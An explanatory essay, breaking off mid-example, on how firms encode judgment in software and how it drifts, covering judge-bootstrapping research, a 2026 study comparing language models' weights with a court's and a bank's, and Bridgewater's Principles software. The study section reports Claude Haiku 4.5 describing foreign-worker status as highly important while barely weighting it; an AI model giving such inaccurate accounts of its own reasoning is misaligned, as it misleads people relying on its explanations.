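# How Organizations Encode Their Judgment in Algorithms, and How the Results Drift from What Was Intended

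## What it means to encode an organization's judgment, and what can drift

Organizations that repeatedly make the same kind of decision, such as whether to buy a security, grant a loan or take down a post, often leave it to software. They first have to turn what their experienced people believe into rules, measurements and cut-off points that a computer can apply on its own. The resulting decisions seldom match exactly what those people had in mind, and the mismatch can grow or shrink over time. Most of the examples come from investment firms, lenders and online platforms, because all three make many such decisions and record them.

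### Three rules, from principle to action

An investment firm may hold, as a principle, that prices which have been rising tend to keep rising for a while. Its researchers turn this into a written rule to own whatever has gone up over the past year and bet against whatever has gone down. They measure each instrument's return over the past twelve months, minus what cash would have earned. The threshold, the score at which the system switches from one action to another, is zero. The software buys futures contracts (agreements to trade something later at a price fixed today) when the score is above zero and sells them when it is below. An early study of such rules, published by Moskowitz, Ooi and Pedersen in 2012, supports the principle. According to a data page in the investment firm AQR's *Alternative Investing* section, the study found that over more than 25 years, an instrument's past twelve-month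 return helped to predict its future return for about a year, after which the effect partly reversed.

Suppose a lender's principle is to lend to people who can and will repay. Its written rule is to decline anyone with more than a 5 percent chance of falling three months behind within two years. Nobody can observe that chance, so the lender's analysts build a score from cues, which are recorded facts about a case that a decision-maker can weigh. The cues here are income, existing debts, missed payments, and length of employment. In the lender's records, applicants who scored about 620 fell behind 5 percent of the time, so the lender sets the threshold at 620. The software approves applicants at or above it and declines the rest.

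An imaginary platform starts from the principle that its members should be able to talk without harassment. Its policy staff write a rule against posts that aim a slur at another member or urge others to pursue that member. A classifier, a program trained on posts that human reviewers have labelled, estimates the probability that each new post breaks the rule, and the software removes any post that scores 0.9 or above. Sometimes it removes a joke between friends, which is a false positive, an action on a case that called for none. A threat in polite language may score 0.3 and stay up, which is a false negative.

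Every step in these chains replaces something broad with something narrower. The lender cares about willingness to repay but records missed payments as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the organization cares about. A person who missed three payments while in hospital therefore gets the same mark as a person who ignored the bills.

### Encoded judgment, intended judgment and a way to measure the difference

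An organization's encoded judgment is the set of decisions an automated system actually makes on its behalf. Its intended judgment is the set of decisions it would make in the same cases if its responsible people considered them carefully. The two already differ somewhat when the system starts, and this difference is called the initial gap. Drift is any later change in the difference between them.

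The initial gap can be large, particularly when an organization buys a system that someone else built for other people's cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside evaluation of a widely used hospital model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The model missed 67 percent of the patients who had sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalized patients. It is hard to believe that any hospital's doctors would have chosen that pattern of alerts if asked beforehand.

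To talk about drift with any precision it helps to have a number. The one used here is a home-made device, not an established statistic. Divergence at time t is the share of current cases, weighted by their stakes, in which the system's decision differs from the one the organization would make on reflection:

D(t) = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The sums run over the cases that reach the system in period t. The weight wᵢ is what is at stake in case i, for example the size of the loan or the number of people who would see the post. The term dᵢ is 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they agree. D(0) is the initial gap, and D(t) − D(0) is the drift since launch.

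Suppose the lender's software departs from considered judgment on 4 percent of salaried applicants and 20 percent of self-employed ones, whose incomes the score handles badly. At launch, nine applicants in ten are salaried. If every case counts equally, divergence is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20, or 5.6 percent. Three years later, the software and the lender's opinion of any given applicant are unchanged, but only six applicants in ten are salaried, so divergence is 10.4 percent. If self-employed applicants ask for loans twice as large as salaried applicants do, and the lender weights cases by loan size, divergence rises from 6.9 to 13.1 percent over the same period.

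An organization can't reconsider every case, so it would have to estimate D from a sample that its people review carefully. Choosing the weights also requires judgment. D can stay the same even as the disagreements change, if new ones replace old ones of the same weight. D also differs from an outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. A loan that goes bad may still have been the right decision given what the lender could have known.

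### Three parts that can move

The lender's divergence grew because its case mix changed. Case mix is the range and frequency of cases that reach the system in a given period. The system can also change, as when an engineer lowers the platform's removal threshold to 0.8 during a bad week and nobody restores it. The organization's judgment can change too. For example, the platform's policy staff may conclude that members who quote a slur to object to it have done nothing wrong, while the classifier keeps removing their posts.

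Only one of these three changes, the engineer's, alters the software, so a system can drift for years while its code stays the same. A well-documented possible example comes from trading. *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (2026) tracks a fast version of the trend rule from 1950 to 2025. This version reacts to much more recent price moves than the twelve-month rule does. Its cumulative profit was essentially flat from 2009 onward, and its performance may have begun to weaken around 2000. Its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, had ranged between 1 and 2.5 over five-year windows, but after 2010 it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fast rules declined most, and the size of the decline varied between asset classes.

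In a history like this the arithmetic stays the same, and the software still buys what has just gone up. But a price rise in 2015 was a different case from the same rise in 1985, because what tended to follow it was different, and a rule that takes in only the rise cannot distinguish them. Whether a firm's divergence grew depends on what the firm wanted. If the firm wanted positions with a reasonable prospect of profit, the divergence grew a great deal. A firm that held the strategy mainly for some other purpose, such as protection in a crash, might still endorse the trades despite the flat line.

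Divergence can also fall for a bad reason. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, a review of how organizations learn from experience, point out that targets change. Researchers most commonly assume that an organization's target follows its own past results, and a target that adapts quickly always stays close to current performance. If the lender's managers gradually come to regard whatever the score approves as a sound loan, D falls even though the loans are no better than before. So it matters a good deal what people compare the system with.

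### Stated values, past decisions and present endorsement

People who say that a system does or does not reflect "our judgment" may have any of three standards in mind. The first is what the organization says it values in its published policies and rule books. The second is its decision policy, meaning the weights it gives to the cues, as an analyst infers them from its past decisions. The third is what its responsible people would endorse now if they looked at the case properly. Intended judgment, as defined above, is the third standard. The first two are evidence about it, though sometimes poor evidence.

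Suppose a freelance nurse with a good income and fairly heavy debts applies to the lender for $20,000. The lender's published policy is to lend on current income, which qualifies the nurse for the full amount. In its past approvals, however, the lender gave great weight to years spent with one employer, so a model that copies those approvals declines the application. The lender's senior staff, after reviewing the file, would offer $10,000. An engineer trying to encode the lender's judgment could defend any of these answers.

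What organizations do routinely differs from their stated rules. The economists Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, warn against confusing the way an organization normally runs with its nominal standards. The official working day may run from nine to five while little productive work gets done before 9:30 or after 4:45. Colleagues expect this and plan around it, so if a few people suddenly returned to the official standard, they would disrupt everyone else. Software that applied the official rules exactly could cause the same disruption. Albiston, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop*, describe a less innocent gap. They report that many organizations practise "symbolic compliance", and that their actions do not necessarily match their public claims or audit reports. The workshop gathered the views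 of 78 participants and did not measure how common this is.

Liu and colleagues describe the decisions an organization makes before it installs a predictive system as a blend of official policy, priority categories and individual discretion. They cite a study by Johnson and Zhang of the priority categories for housing vouchers, which found that the categories loosely combined old distinctions about who among the poor deserves help, a preference for people with local ties, and concern for health. Some of these aims compete, and nobody had formally specified what housing outcome the categories were meant to achieve. A model fitted to these past decisions will reproduce the blend, including the parts that no one would now defend.

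Present endorsement is also difficult to establish because an organization may contain several. The economist Gibbons highlights the emphasis on "unresolved conflict" inside organizations in Richard Cyert and James March's 1963 book on how firms behave. Nelson and Winter describe routine as a truce between people with different interests, whose terms are never fully explicit and often not explicit at all. A lender's sales staff may want a threshold of 600 and its risk staff 640. While loan officers decide case by case, both sides can accept the results because neither has to give up its preferred threshold in principle. Software has to be given a single number, so the lender must say whose reflection counts before anyone can calculate D. Writing the system may bring the disagreement into the open for the first time.

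### Rules as stored experience

Organization theorists described rules as a kind of program well before most firms had computers. *What Is Routine Dynamics?* (Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea through the middle of the twentieth century. In 1958, March and Herbert Simon wrote of "performance programs", fixed responses to a defined stimulus that an organization has learned over time, so that its members no longer search for an answer and have little left to choose. Cyert and March held that stable standard operating procedures let a firm cope with uncertainty and make decisions effectively. The connection with computing is nearly as old. Stanford's library catalogues *Models in a Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (Cyert, March and Feigenbaum, 1959) under artificial intelligence and expert systems.

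Nelson and Winter took the idea furthest, arguing that organizations largely "remember by doing". Manuals and files help, but most of an organization's knowledge is in the habits of people who know their jobs and can read each other's signals. They keep it fresh by using it every day. No complete written account exists, because much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that the people who have it cannot fully put it into words.

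Routines, as Levitt and March put it, make "the lessons, but not the history" available to people who were not there. A new loan officer learns that the firm is wary of restaurant owners without learning about the three bad loans in 1991 that made it so. This is efficient, but it leaves the officer unable to tell when the reason no longer applies. A line of code has the same limitation, and it also lacks the variation that people introduce when they perform a routine. Feldman and colleagues report field studies that found more variety in routines than earlier theory had allowed, and found that routines can themselves be a source of change. Some of that variation is error, but some of it adapts the routine to new conditions. Levitt and March observed that automation makes the retrieval of routines more reliable but also removes the lucky experiments that unreliable retrieval produces, and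 so probably makes learning harder for the organization.

### Why firms automate anyway

The most obvious reason to encode judgment in an algorithm is consistency. Two loan officers may treat the same application differently, and one officer may treat it differently from one day to the next, whereas a fixed scoring rule gives it the same result every time. Another reason is scale, since no platform could pay people to read every post before it appears. Cost also matters. Levitt and March noted in 1988 that computers encouraged firms to automate routines by making them much cheaper to record. In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) review research that credits algorithms with more accurate decisions, cheaper coordination and faster learning. They add a motive that this research tends to omit, which is that algorithms give managers a new way to direct, evaluate and discipline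 staff. A firm that limits overrides, in which staff depart from the system's output in a particular case, gains both consistency and control.

Automating a practice does more than speed it up. Liu and colleagues argue that adding a predictive model to an organization's process amounts to a change of policy, because it alters how the people around it make decisions. A lender that buys credit scores to save labor may therefore change whom it lends to without anyone having proposed the change.

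Some firms have a more personal motive, which is to keep the judgment of a founder or star expert after that person has gone. Nelson and Winter point out that an important piece of knowledge is sometimes stored only in one employee's memory. When that employee leaves, the successor has to learn the job more or less from scratch, using whatever clues remain and help from colleagues who may be using the vacancy to redefine the job in their own favor. As Nelson and Winter put it, the routine will "mutate". Software keeps whatever part of the expert's knowledge has reached the code, but some of that knowledge may never reach it. Nelson and Winter repeat a story from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who watched a new imported machine for blowing electric lamp bulbs start work in Hungary. An identical machine was running successfully in Germany, but the Hungarian one failed to produce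 a single flawless bulb for a whole year.

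## Getting the judgment out of people: written rules or past decisions

An organization can put its experts' judgment into software by asking them for their rules and having programmers write those rules as code, or by fitting a statistical model to the experts' past decisions. Asking misses whatever the experts cannot put into words, as the story of the Hungarian bulb machine suggests. A fitted model can reproduce some of that unspoken knowledge, but it also reproduces the experts' mistakes and prejudices, because the record of decisions doesn't show which ones were wrong.

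### Asking experts for their rules

In 1962 Geoffrey Clarkson published a computer simulation of a trust investment officer, a bank employee who chooses securities for clients whose money the bank manages. Clarkson studied one officer, partly by having the officer think aloud while choosing, and turned the results into a sequence of tests. These covered what the client wanted from the account, which industries suited that aim, and which companies in those industries were acceptable. The program chose portfolios for a few accounts, and many of its choices matched the officer's. This was good evidence that a program could follow one expert's procedure, though it didn't show whether the procedure made money. Investment firms such as Bridgewater later traded by written rules.

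A written rule is usually much simpler than the belief behind it. *Algorithms as organizational figuration* (Dahlman, Gulbrandsen and Just, 2021) describes a Danish start-up whose founders wanted to move pension savings into sustainable investments. Its software checks the names of the companies in a portfolio and excludes the portfolio if any of them is engaged in fossil fuels, weapons or tobacco. Customers can understand this rule and staff can check it. But it treats an oil company that is building wind farms like one that is not, and it allows a clothing company that pollutes rivers, though the founders may well have opinions about both cases.

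Rules can also fail in situations their writers did not foresee. Albiston and colleagues describe self-driving cars that blocked traffic by stopping for obstacles they could not identify. Engineers had the cars pull over instead, and one car then dragged a pedestrian along the road as it tried to do so.

Experts sometimes disagree about the rule because they are arguing about facts and values at once. The psychologist Robyn Dawes describes such a case in his 1979 review article, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides were arguing for or against particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers only what a bullet should do. They said it should stop a person from shooting back, avoid serious injury, and spare bystanders.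 Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each point. The policymakers could not agree on how much each point mattered, so the researchers weighted all three equally. The winning bullet had more stopping power than the existing one and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it. Dawes notes that the problem was easier than it looked, because all but eight of the bullets were worse than some rival, so any set of weights would have picked one of those eight.

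### Fitting a rule to what managers did

In *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making* (1963), Edward Bowman tested rules for scheduling production and employment that took their weights from factory managers' own past decisions. The usual method was to derive the weights from a model of the firm's costs. There were half a dozen test cases. According to Remus (1974), in *Utilization of an Executive Decision Game to Test Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory*, they included ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint plants around Boston.

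To build such a rule, an analyst lists the facts the manager had each month, such as the stock in the warehouse and the expected sales. The analyst then uses regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights on those facts that best reproduce the manager's decisions. From then on, the company uses the weights to make the decision. Bowman defended this method by arguing that experienced managers decide well on average but erratically. They react to a worrying phone call or a bad mood, and the regression averages out such reactions.

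A little algebra, which Remus sets out, shows when this should work. Suppose that cost rises with the square of the distance from the best decision. If the manager's average decision is off by b, and individual decisions scatter around that average with a standard deviation of s, the average extra cost is

c(b² + s²)

where c is a constant. A rule that reproduces the manager's average removes the s² and keeps the b². Take a month in which a paint plant ought to have 100 workers, and set c at 1. A manager who in such months hires 103 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, incurs an extra cost of 9 + 25 = 34, and the rule cuts it to 9. If the manager's average is 108, the extra cost is 64 + 25 = 89 and the rule only cuts it to 64. Bowman believed that scatter usually costs firms more than bias does, which is true exactly when b is smaller than s.

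Tests of the theory mostly supported the rules but gave less support to that belief. Howard Kunreuther's *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making* (1969) examined production planning at an electronics firm. When the manager had little information about future sales, a rule based on average past behavior did considerably better than the manager's initial plans. Remus fitted rules to the prices, marketing budgets and production volumes that teams of students chose over eight rounds of a business game. The lower-ranked teams were more erratic, but they were also more biased, and the bias shrank as play went on. Remus's *Testing Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory Using a Competitive Gaming Environment* (1978) reports the same pattern. Bowman had experienced managers in mind, not students in an introductory course, so the result is more a warning about whose decisions to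 copy than a refutation. A firm that fits a rule to the decisions of people who are still learning will preserve errors that those people would soon have corrected.

### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

Psychologists arrived at the same idea independently and tested it on a larger scale. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalyzed ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had used personality-test profiles of 11 scores each to rate 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could correlate the ratings with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28.

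Goldberg then fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. The typical model scored 0.31, and 86 percent of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72 percent of the comparisons. Replacing an expert with a model of that expert's own judgments became known as bootstrapping.

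It may seem odd that a copy should beat the original. The explanation comes from the lens model, a framework that the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed and that Kenneth Hammond and others turned into equations. It treats a judgment J as a weighted sum of cues C:

J = β₀ + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + …

The outcome that the judge is trying to predict gets its own weighted sum of the same cues. The judge's accuracy r then depends on how the two sums compare:

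r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and it was 0.46 in Goldberg's data. Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's own ratings, and it averaged 0.77. G is the correlation between the two sums, 0.68, and it measures how good the judge's weights are. C (here a single number, not a cue) is the correlation between the parts of the diagnoses and the ratings that the two sums leave unexplained. It was 0.08, so the psychologists had a little insight that no weighted sum could express.

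A model of the judge applies its weights with perfect consistency, so its accuracy is G·Rₑ, or 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The psychologist's inconsistency multiplies that by 0.77, leaving 0.24, and the extra insight adds about 0.05. The total is 0.29, close to the 0.28 that Goldberg measured. The model is more accurate because the psychologist loses more to inconsistency (0.07) than the extra insight adds (0.05).

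The equation also shows why systematic error survives in the model. If the psychologists give weight to a score that has nothing to do with psychosis, their G is lower, and the model's G is exactly the same as theirs. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning from the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that judges who share a misconception will pass it on to any model of them.

This partly helps an organization that wants software to apply its considered judgment. Few loan officers would defend both decisions if shown that they had treated two identical applications differently, so a model that removes the inconsistency may match the lender's intended judgment better than the officers' daily decisions did. Removing inconsistency doesn't help where officers consistently did something they would not defend.

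### What the expert contributes

Dawes asked whether these models succeed because they capture an expert's skill in weighing the cues. To find out, he and a colleague, Corrigan, built 10,000 models for each of five tasks, choosing the weights at random except for the sign. A cue that ought to count in favor always did, but by an arbitrary amount. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the truth.

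| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
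| Value of ellipses under an artificial formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights, and equal weights did better. So the experts contributed mostly by knowing which cues matter and in which direction. Dawes cites a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease that supports this. Doctors examined biopsies, recorded several features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded predicted survival time.

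Dawes knew of one apparent exception, which involved loan officers. In a 1976 study by Libby, 43 officers from small and large banks used five financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers were right about 74 percent of the firms, and models of the officers were right about 72 percent. Goldberg later noticed that several of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, so he rescaled them and fitted the models again. This time 72 percent of the models beat their officers. Fitting a model to past decisions is therefore not fully automatic, since the analyst's choice of how to record a cue determined whether the officers or the models did better. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 percent of the firms correctly, and only 9 of the 43 officers did better.

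### Measuring agreement between two sets of weights

Even if nearly any sensible weights predict about equally well, the choice of weights matters a great deal to an individual applicant, because two rules with the same overall accuracy can approve different people. An organization that wants its own policy carried out needs to compare the weights themselves.

One way to do this is to treat each set of weights as an arrow and measure the angle between the two arrows. The cosine of that angle is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions, 0 if they have nothing in common, and −1 if they are exactly opposed. For weights a and b,

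cos θ = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

Suppose an analyst measures each cue in standard deviations above or below its average, and finds that a lender's past decisions imply weights of 2 on income, −3 on missed payments and 6 on years with one employer. A piece of software gives the same cues weights of 6, −3 and 2. Multiplying each pair of weights and adding the products gives 12 + 9 + 12 = 33. The squares of each set of weights add up to 49, so each arrow has a length of 7, and the cosine of the angle between them is 33/(7 × 7), or about 0.67.

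Suppose a freelance nurse has above-average income by one standard deviation, average missed payments, and below-average time with one employer by one standard deviation. The lender's weights give the nurse a score of 2 − 6 = −4, and the software's give 6 − 2 = 4. If both approve anyone who scores above zero, only the software approves the nurse. An angle with a cosine of 0.67 is nearly 48 degrees, so if the cues are uncorrelated and follow bell curves, the two policies will disagree on about 48/180 of applicants, or a little over a quarter. The weighted version of this share is the divergence defined in the previous section, provided that the lender would stand by its past policy.

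The cosine doesn't depend on thresholds. Software with weights of 1, −1.5 and 3 has a cosine of 1 with the lender's weights, but would decline almost everybody if someone set its threshold high enough.

### Ten language models and two institutions

Language models give this old method a new use, because an organization can now give a case to a model that nobody has fitted to its decisions. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) measured whether such models weigh cues as the organization did. Their first test used 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, turned each case into 45 yes-or-no features, such as whether there had been a delay, and ten models then decided the cases from these features. Weller and Barkett fitted one set of weights to the court's decisions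 and one to each model's, then calculated the cosine similarity between the court's weights and each model's.

Without guidance, the models scored from −0.21 to 0.84. GPT-5.4-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 all scored above 0.82, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, Gemma 4 and Minimax M2.7 scored between 0.59 and 0.75. Mistral Large, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored near zero, and GPT-5.4-nano scored lowest. Neither price nor general benchmark results explained the ranking. Models that weighted the features more like the court did also reached the court's verdict more often (correlation 0.85).

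Weller and Barkett next described the court's policy to the models in words, calling each feature a strong, moderate or weak indicator according to its fitted weight. Eight of the ten models moved toward the court. The gain was statistically significant for three that had started low or in the middle: GPT-5.4-nano rose by 0.91, Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.68 and Minimax M2.7 by 0.18. Telling the models how their own weights differed from the court's and having them correct themselves was less reliable. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.76 but lowered Grok, which was already close to the court, by 0.35.

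The second test used a well-known set of German consumer credit data with 1,000 cases and 20 cues. Weller and Barkett compared five of the ten models on 600 cases, half good risks and half bad. All five began between −0.25 and 0.06. Their verdicts matched the data 44 to 54 percent of the time, about what chance would produce, whereas a simple regression on the cues reached 71.5 percent. Although the models were similarly accurate, DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5 percent of applicants a good risk, while GPT-5.4-mini gave that rating to 68 percent of the same applicants.

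All five models moved closer to the bank's policy when told what it was, but none ended above 0.21. On average, the weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35 and the weight on the length of the loan from 0.06 to 0.18. The bank's policy also gave a weight of 0.16 to the applicant's sex and marital status and 0.13 to foreign-worker status, not far from the 0.17 for time in a job, but the models did not take up those weights. The average weight on sex and marital status went from 0.08 to 0.07, and the weight on foreign-worker status fell in four models and stayed the same in the fifth. In Claude Haiku 4.5 it fell from 0.15 to 0.03, even though that model had labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 57 percent of its cases, so anyone relying on its explanations would have misunderstood the model's policy.

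Weller and Barkett describe this as resistance to the bank's use of protected attributes, meaning characteristics that discrimination law covers. They say the models' training may have taught them not to use such attributes, or the models may be unable to adopt an arbitrary policy, whether ethical or not. The first explanation fits better with the rise in the weights on ordinary cues. But a model that does no better than chance on a task gives little evidence about what its training keeps it from learning. If the first explanation is right, a bank that no longer defends the weight it gave protected attributes should welcome the models' failure to copy its past decisions, since that failure brings the software closer to the judgment the bank intends.

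These numbers are tentative. The method assumes that every policy is a weighted sum of the chosen cues, but such a sum only partly captured the court's own decisions. GPT-5.4-mini prepared the court profiles and also ranked first on them, which may be a coincidence. Two institutions and a handful of models are too few to show how common either pattern is.

The credit data, which are decades old, raise a bigger problem. Weller and Barkett treat the labels "good" and "bad" as the bank's decisions, but other users of the data commonly read them as a record of whether borrowers kept to their contracts. If they are right, the fitted weights describe which borrowers repaid, not how the bank's officers thought, and the second test provides little evidence about copying an organization's policy. The court test does not have this problem and is the better evidence that a written statement of policy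 can change how a model weighs a case. The same comparison of weights can also serve as an audit of a system already in use.

### Recruiters who could not explain their choices

In practice the two approaches tend to merge, because experts often discover what they think only when they see particular cases. Coron and Porcher (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Algorithm Construction*, describe an example from a large French telecommunications company in 2016 and 2017. The company received more than 100,000 CVs a year, and about two-thirds of applications did not fit the job. Its data scientists wrote a program that scored each CV by comparing its words with those in the job advertisement. They then went through CVs one by one with recruiters, learned their preferences, and adjusted the program by hand.

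To test the program, recruiters picked the best 20 CVs for a job and the data scientists compared them with the program's top 20. The lists matched 84 percent of the time. Both rejected the hopeless applications, but the program dropped one or two of every ten CVs that a recruiter kept. The data scientist who ran the test could not say why, "because there is a lot of intuition involved". This account comes from a single interview, and the 84 percent figure would be more informative alongside the rate at which two recruiters agree with each other. If that rate is also 84 percent, the program was as close to the recruiters as they were to one another. A rate of 98 percent would mean the recruiters shared a criterion that nobody had managed to write down.

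The company's lawyers and data scientists also disagreed about whether to include gender in the data. The lawyers wanted to leave it out to prevent discrimination, while the data scientists wanted it in so that they could detect and correct bias in past decisions. The lawyers and the personnel department won. But a program can still learn a preference for men from other words in a CV, and this is harder to notice without the gender data.

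In a two-year ethnography published in 2021, Elmira van den Broek, Anastasia Sergeeva and Marleen Huysman saw experts' thinking change as a large international organization worked with a hiring system. The developers had meant to keep the hiring experts out and use data to predict who would do well, but they ended up combining machine learning with the experts' knowledge. Working with the system led people to reconsider how they knew what they claimed to know. If criteria shift like this during a project, rules written in its first month will be out of date before launch.

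### How much to codify

The main argument for codifying judgment is that experts differ from one another, which psychologists call noise. When Goldberg's psychologists judged the same 861 profiles, the most accurate one's judgments had a correlation of 0.39 with the diagnoses and the least accurate one's 0.14. Even if every loan officer were perfectly consistent, an applicant's chances would still depend on which officer reviewed the application. A single rule removes that variation, and people can inspect and correct it in one place. Dawes found no study in which expert judgment had beaten statistical prediction when both used the same recorded information, and he also thought such rules were ethically better.

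But organizations employ experts partly to notice what nobody has recorded. A loan officer who visits a restaurant may see that the kitchen is filthy, or that there is a queue down the street on a Tuesday. Comparisons that restrict the expert and the model to the same recorded cues cannot measure the value of such observations. The regression also averages away every departure from an expert's usual policy, including those made for a good reason. And when 29 people judge separately, some of their errors cancel out, whereas a mistake in a shared rule affects every case in the same direction. A lender that relies on one badly weighted score may reject every freelancer, while a lender whose officers vary in their distrust of the self-employed will still approve some.

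For common cases with good records, the evidence favors the rule, but how large an advantage experts have in unusual cases remains uncertain. Goldberg's data also suggest an alternative that organizations could use more. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings reached 0.35, better than the typical psychologist or the typical model. A model of that average reached 0.33, slightly worse, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency and modeling could only lose insight. Having 29 people judge every case is too expensive, but a lender could have several officers independently rate the same few hundred files, fit its rule to their average, and then ask them to discuss the files on which the rule and the group disagree most.

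## Bridgewater: a founder's principles turned into software

Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund in Westport, Connecticut, has twice tried to put its founder's judgment into software. Ray Dalio, who started the firm in a New York apartment in 1975, first wrote rules for trading and had computers apply them. Later he wrote hundreds of rules for managing people, and the firm built software for those as well. This second effort involved combining the opinions of many employees and giving some more weight than others, so somebody had to decide whose opinions counted most.

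### Trading rules on a legal pad

Bridgewater traces its method to a bond-trading system from 1980, handwritten on a yellow legal pad. Brendan McManus, who leads the firm's applied AI team, described it in a talk translated into Chinese in Wallstreetcn's *桥水的“AI改革”*. Anyone who wanted to make a trade had to write down exactly why it should work, as a chain of causes and effects, so colleagues could look for mistakes. Whenever they learned something, they crossed out an old rule and wrote a new one.

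One such rule was that a country's currency will fall if its interest rates fall, so the fund should bet against the currency. Rob Copeland, a New York Times reporter, describes it in an article adapted from *The Fund*, his critical 2023 history of the firm. Many other rules followed trends, like the twelve-month rule described earlier.

GIC's *Principles to Algos to Success* (2020), a summary by Singapore's sovereign wealth fund of a talk by Dalio, explains how such notes become software. Investors compare each trade's result with what they had expected, and over time they build up criteria clear enough for a computer to apply. *Dalio Principles*, a reader's collection of passages from his 2017 book, recommends back-testing the criteria, or working out how they would have performed in the past, and then running them alongside one's own thinking. When the computer's decision differed from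 his, Dalio says, he looked for the reason. Usually he had overlooked something, but sometimes the program lacked a criterion and he added it.

This is a good way to find divergence because it compares the system's decisions with an expert's as they are made, and either can turn out to be wrong. Writing down the reasons also helps because people often keep using a rule after they have forgotten why it was adopted. An investor who reads that a rule depends on central banks behaving in a certain way can notice when they stop.

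Yet the summary of Dalio's talk also describes the rules as "timeless and universal", which is hard to reconcile with crossing them out. Copeland thinks they lost their advantage once cheap computing let any trader write and follow similar ones. Both could be right, since a rule about cause and effect can stay true but stop making money once everybody trades on it.

### Hundreds of rules for people

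The management rules began with a complaint in 1993, when, according to Dalio (2017), three senior colleagues invited him to dinner to tell him how he affected people and morale. They first sent him a memo, the gist of which was that his way of operating was having a bad effect. Bridgewater dates its first philosophy statement to 1997. Copeland, interviewed in Rational Reminder's *Episode 292*, dates the Principles to about 2005, when they were ten or so items in a Word document. They grew to book length, and in *Principles*, Dalio (2011) asked readers above all to think for themselves.

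Dalio's list of principles kept growing. Mathews (2023), in *Speaking at a Fortune event, Ray Dalio publicly addresses the bombshell book*, quotes a scene from Copeland's book in which Jon Rubinstein, a senior hire who had helped create the iPod at Apple, told Dalio that he had 375 principles and that they were really "an instruction manual". An instruction manual is more useful than a set of principles for writing software.

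Employees carried iPads and graded one another on attributes such as "Dealing With Ambiguity". The firm called these grades Dots. Financial Advisor magazine, which reported on the firm in Dalio's time, put the total at about 3 million, or roughly 2,000 per employee. Each person had a "Baseball Card" that showed ratings on about 75 attributes, and anyone could look at anyone else's.

*The World’s Biggest Hedge Fund is Embedding Its Founder’s Brain* (Morris, 2016) relays a Wall Street Journal report of a more ambitious plan, the Principles Operating System. It would take in peer reviews and test results, assign people to tasks, and give them detailed instructions on how to do the work and use their time. It would also guide hiring, firing and promotion. David Ferrucci, who had led the creation of IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, oversaw the project. According to the Journal, a major motive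 was to preserve Dalio's outlook in code after he left.

Parts of this system existed. Financial Advisor lists an app that matched people to jobs by their Dots, another that helped settle disputes according to the Principles, and a third that coached people through decisions. Senior managers and board members were also drafting a charter with rules for weighting people's votes and amending the Principles. Copeland told Rational Reminder that Dalio spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the technology, that no other company adopted it at scale, and that Bridgewater eventually dropped much of it. Bridgewater is private, so outsiders can't easily check the spending figure.

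### How believability weighting works

Dalio's website, Principles, defines believable people on a subject as those who have repeatedly succeeded at it and can explain the causes behind their conclusions. When employees voted, an app called the Dot Collector showed both the plain average and an average weighted by believability. If both averages favored the same choice, the group moved on. If they conflicted, people tried again to agree, and if they couldn't, the group normally went with the weighted result.

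Suppose four people score a proposal out of 10, and the firm will go ahead if the average reaches 6. The founder has a weight of 5 and scores it 3. Three colleagues with a weight of 1 each score it 8. The plain average is (3 + 8 + 8 + 8)/4 = 6.75, so the proposal passes. The weighted average is

(5 × 3 + 1 × 8 + 1 × 8 + 1 × 8) / (5 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 39/8 = 4.875

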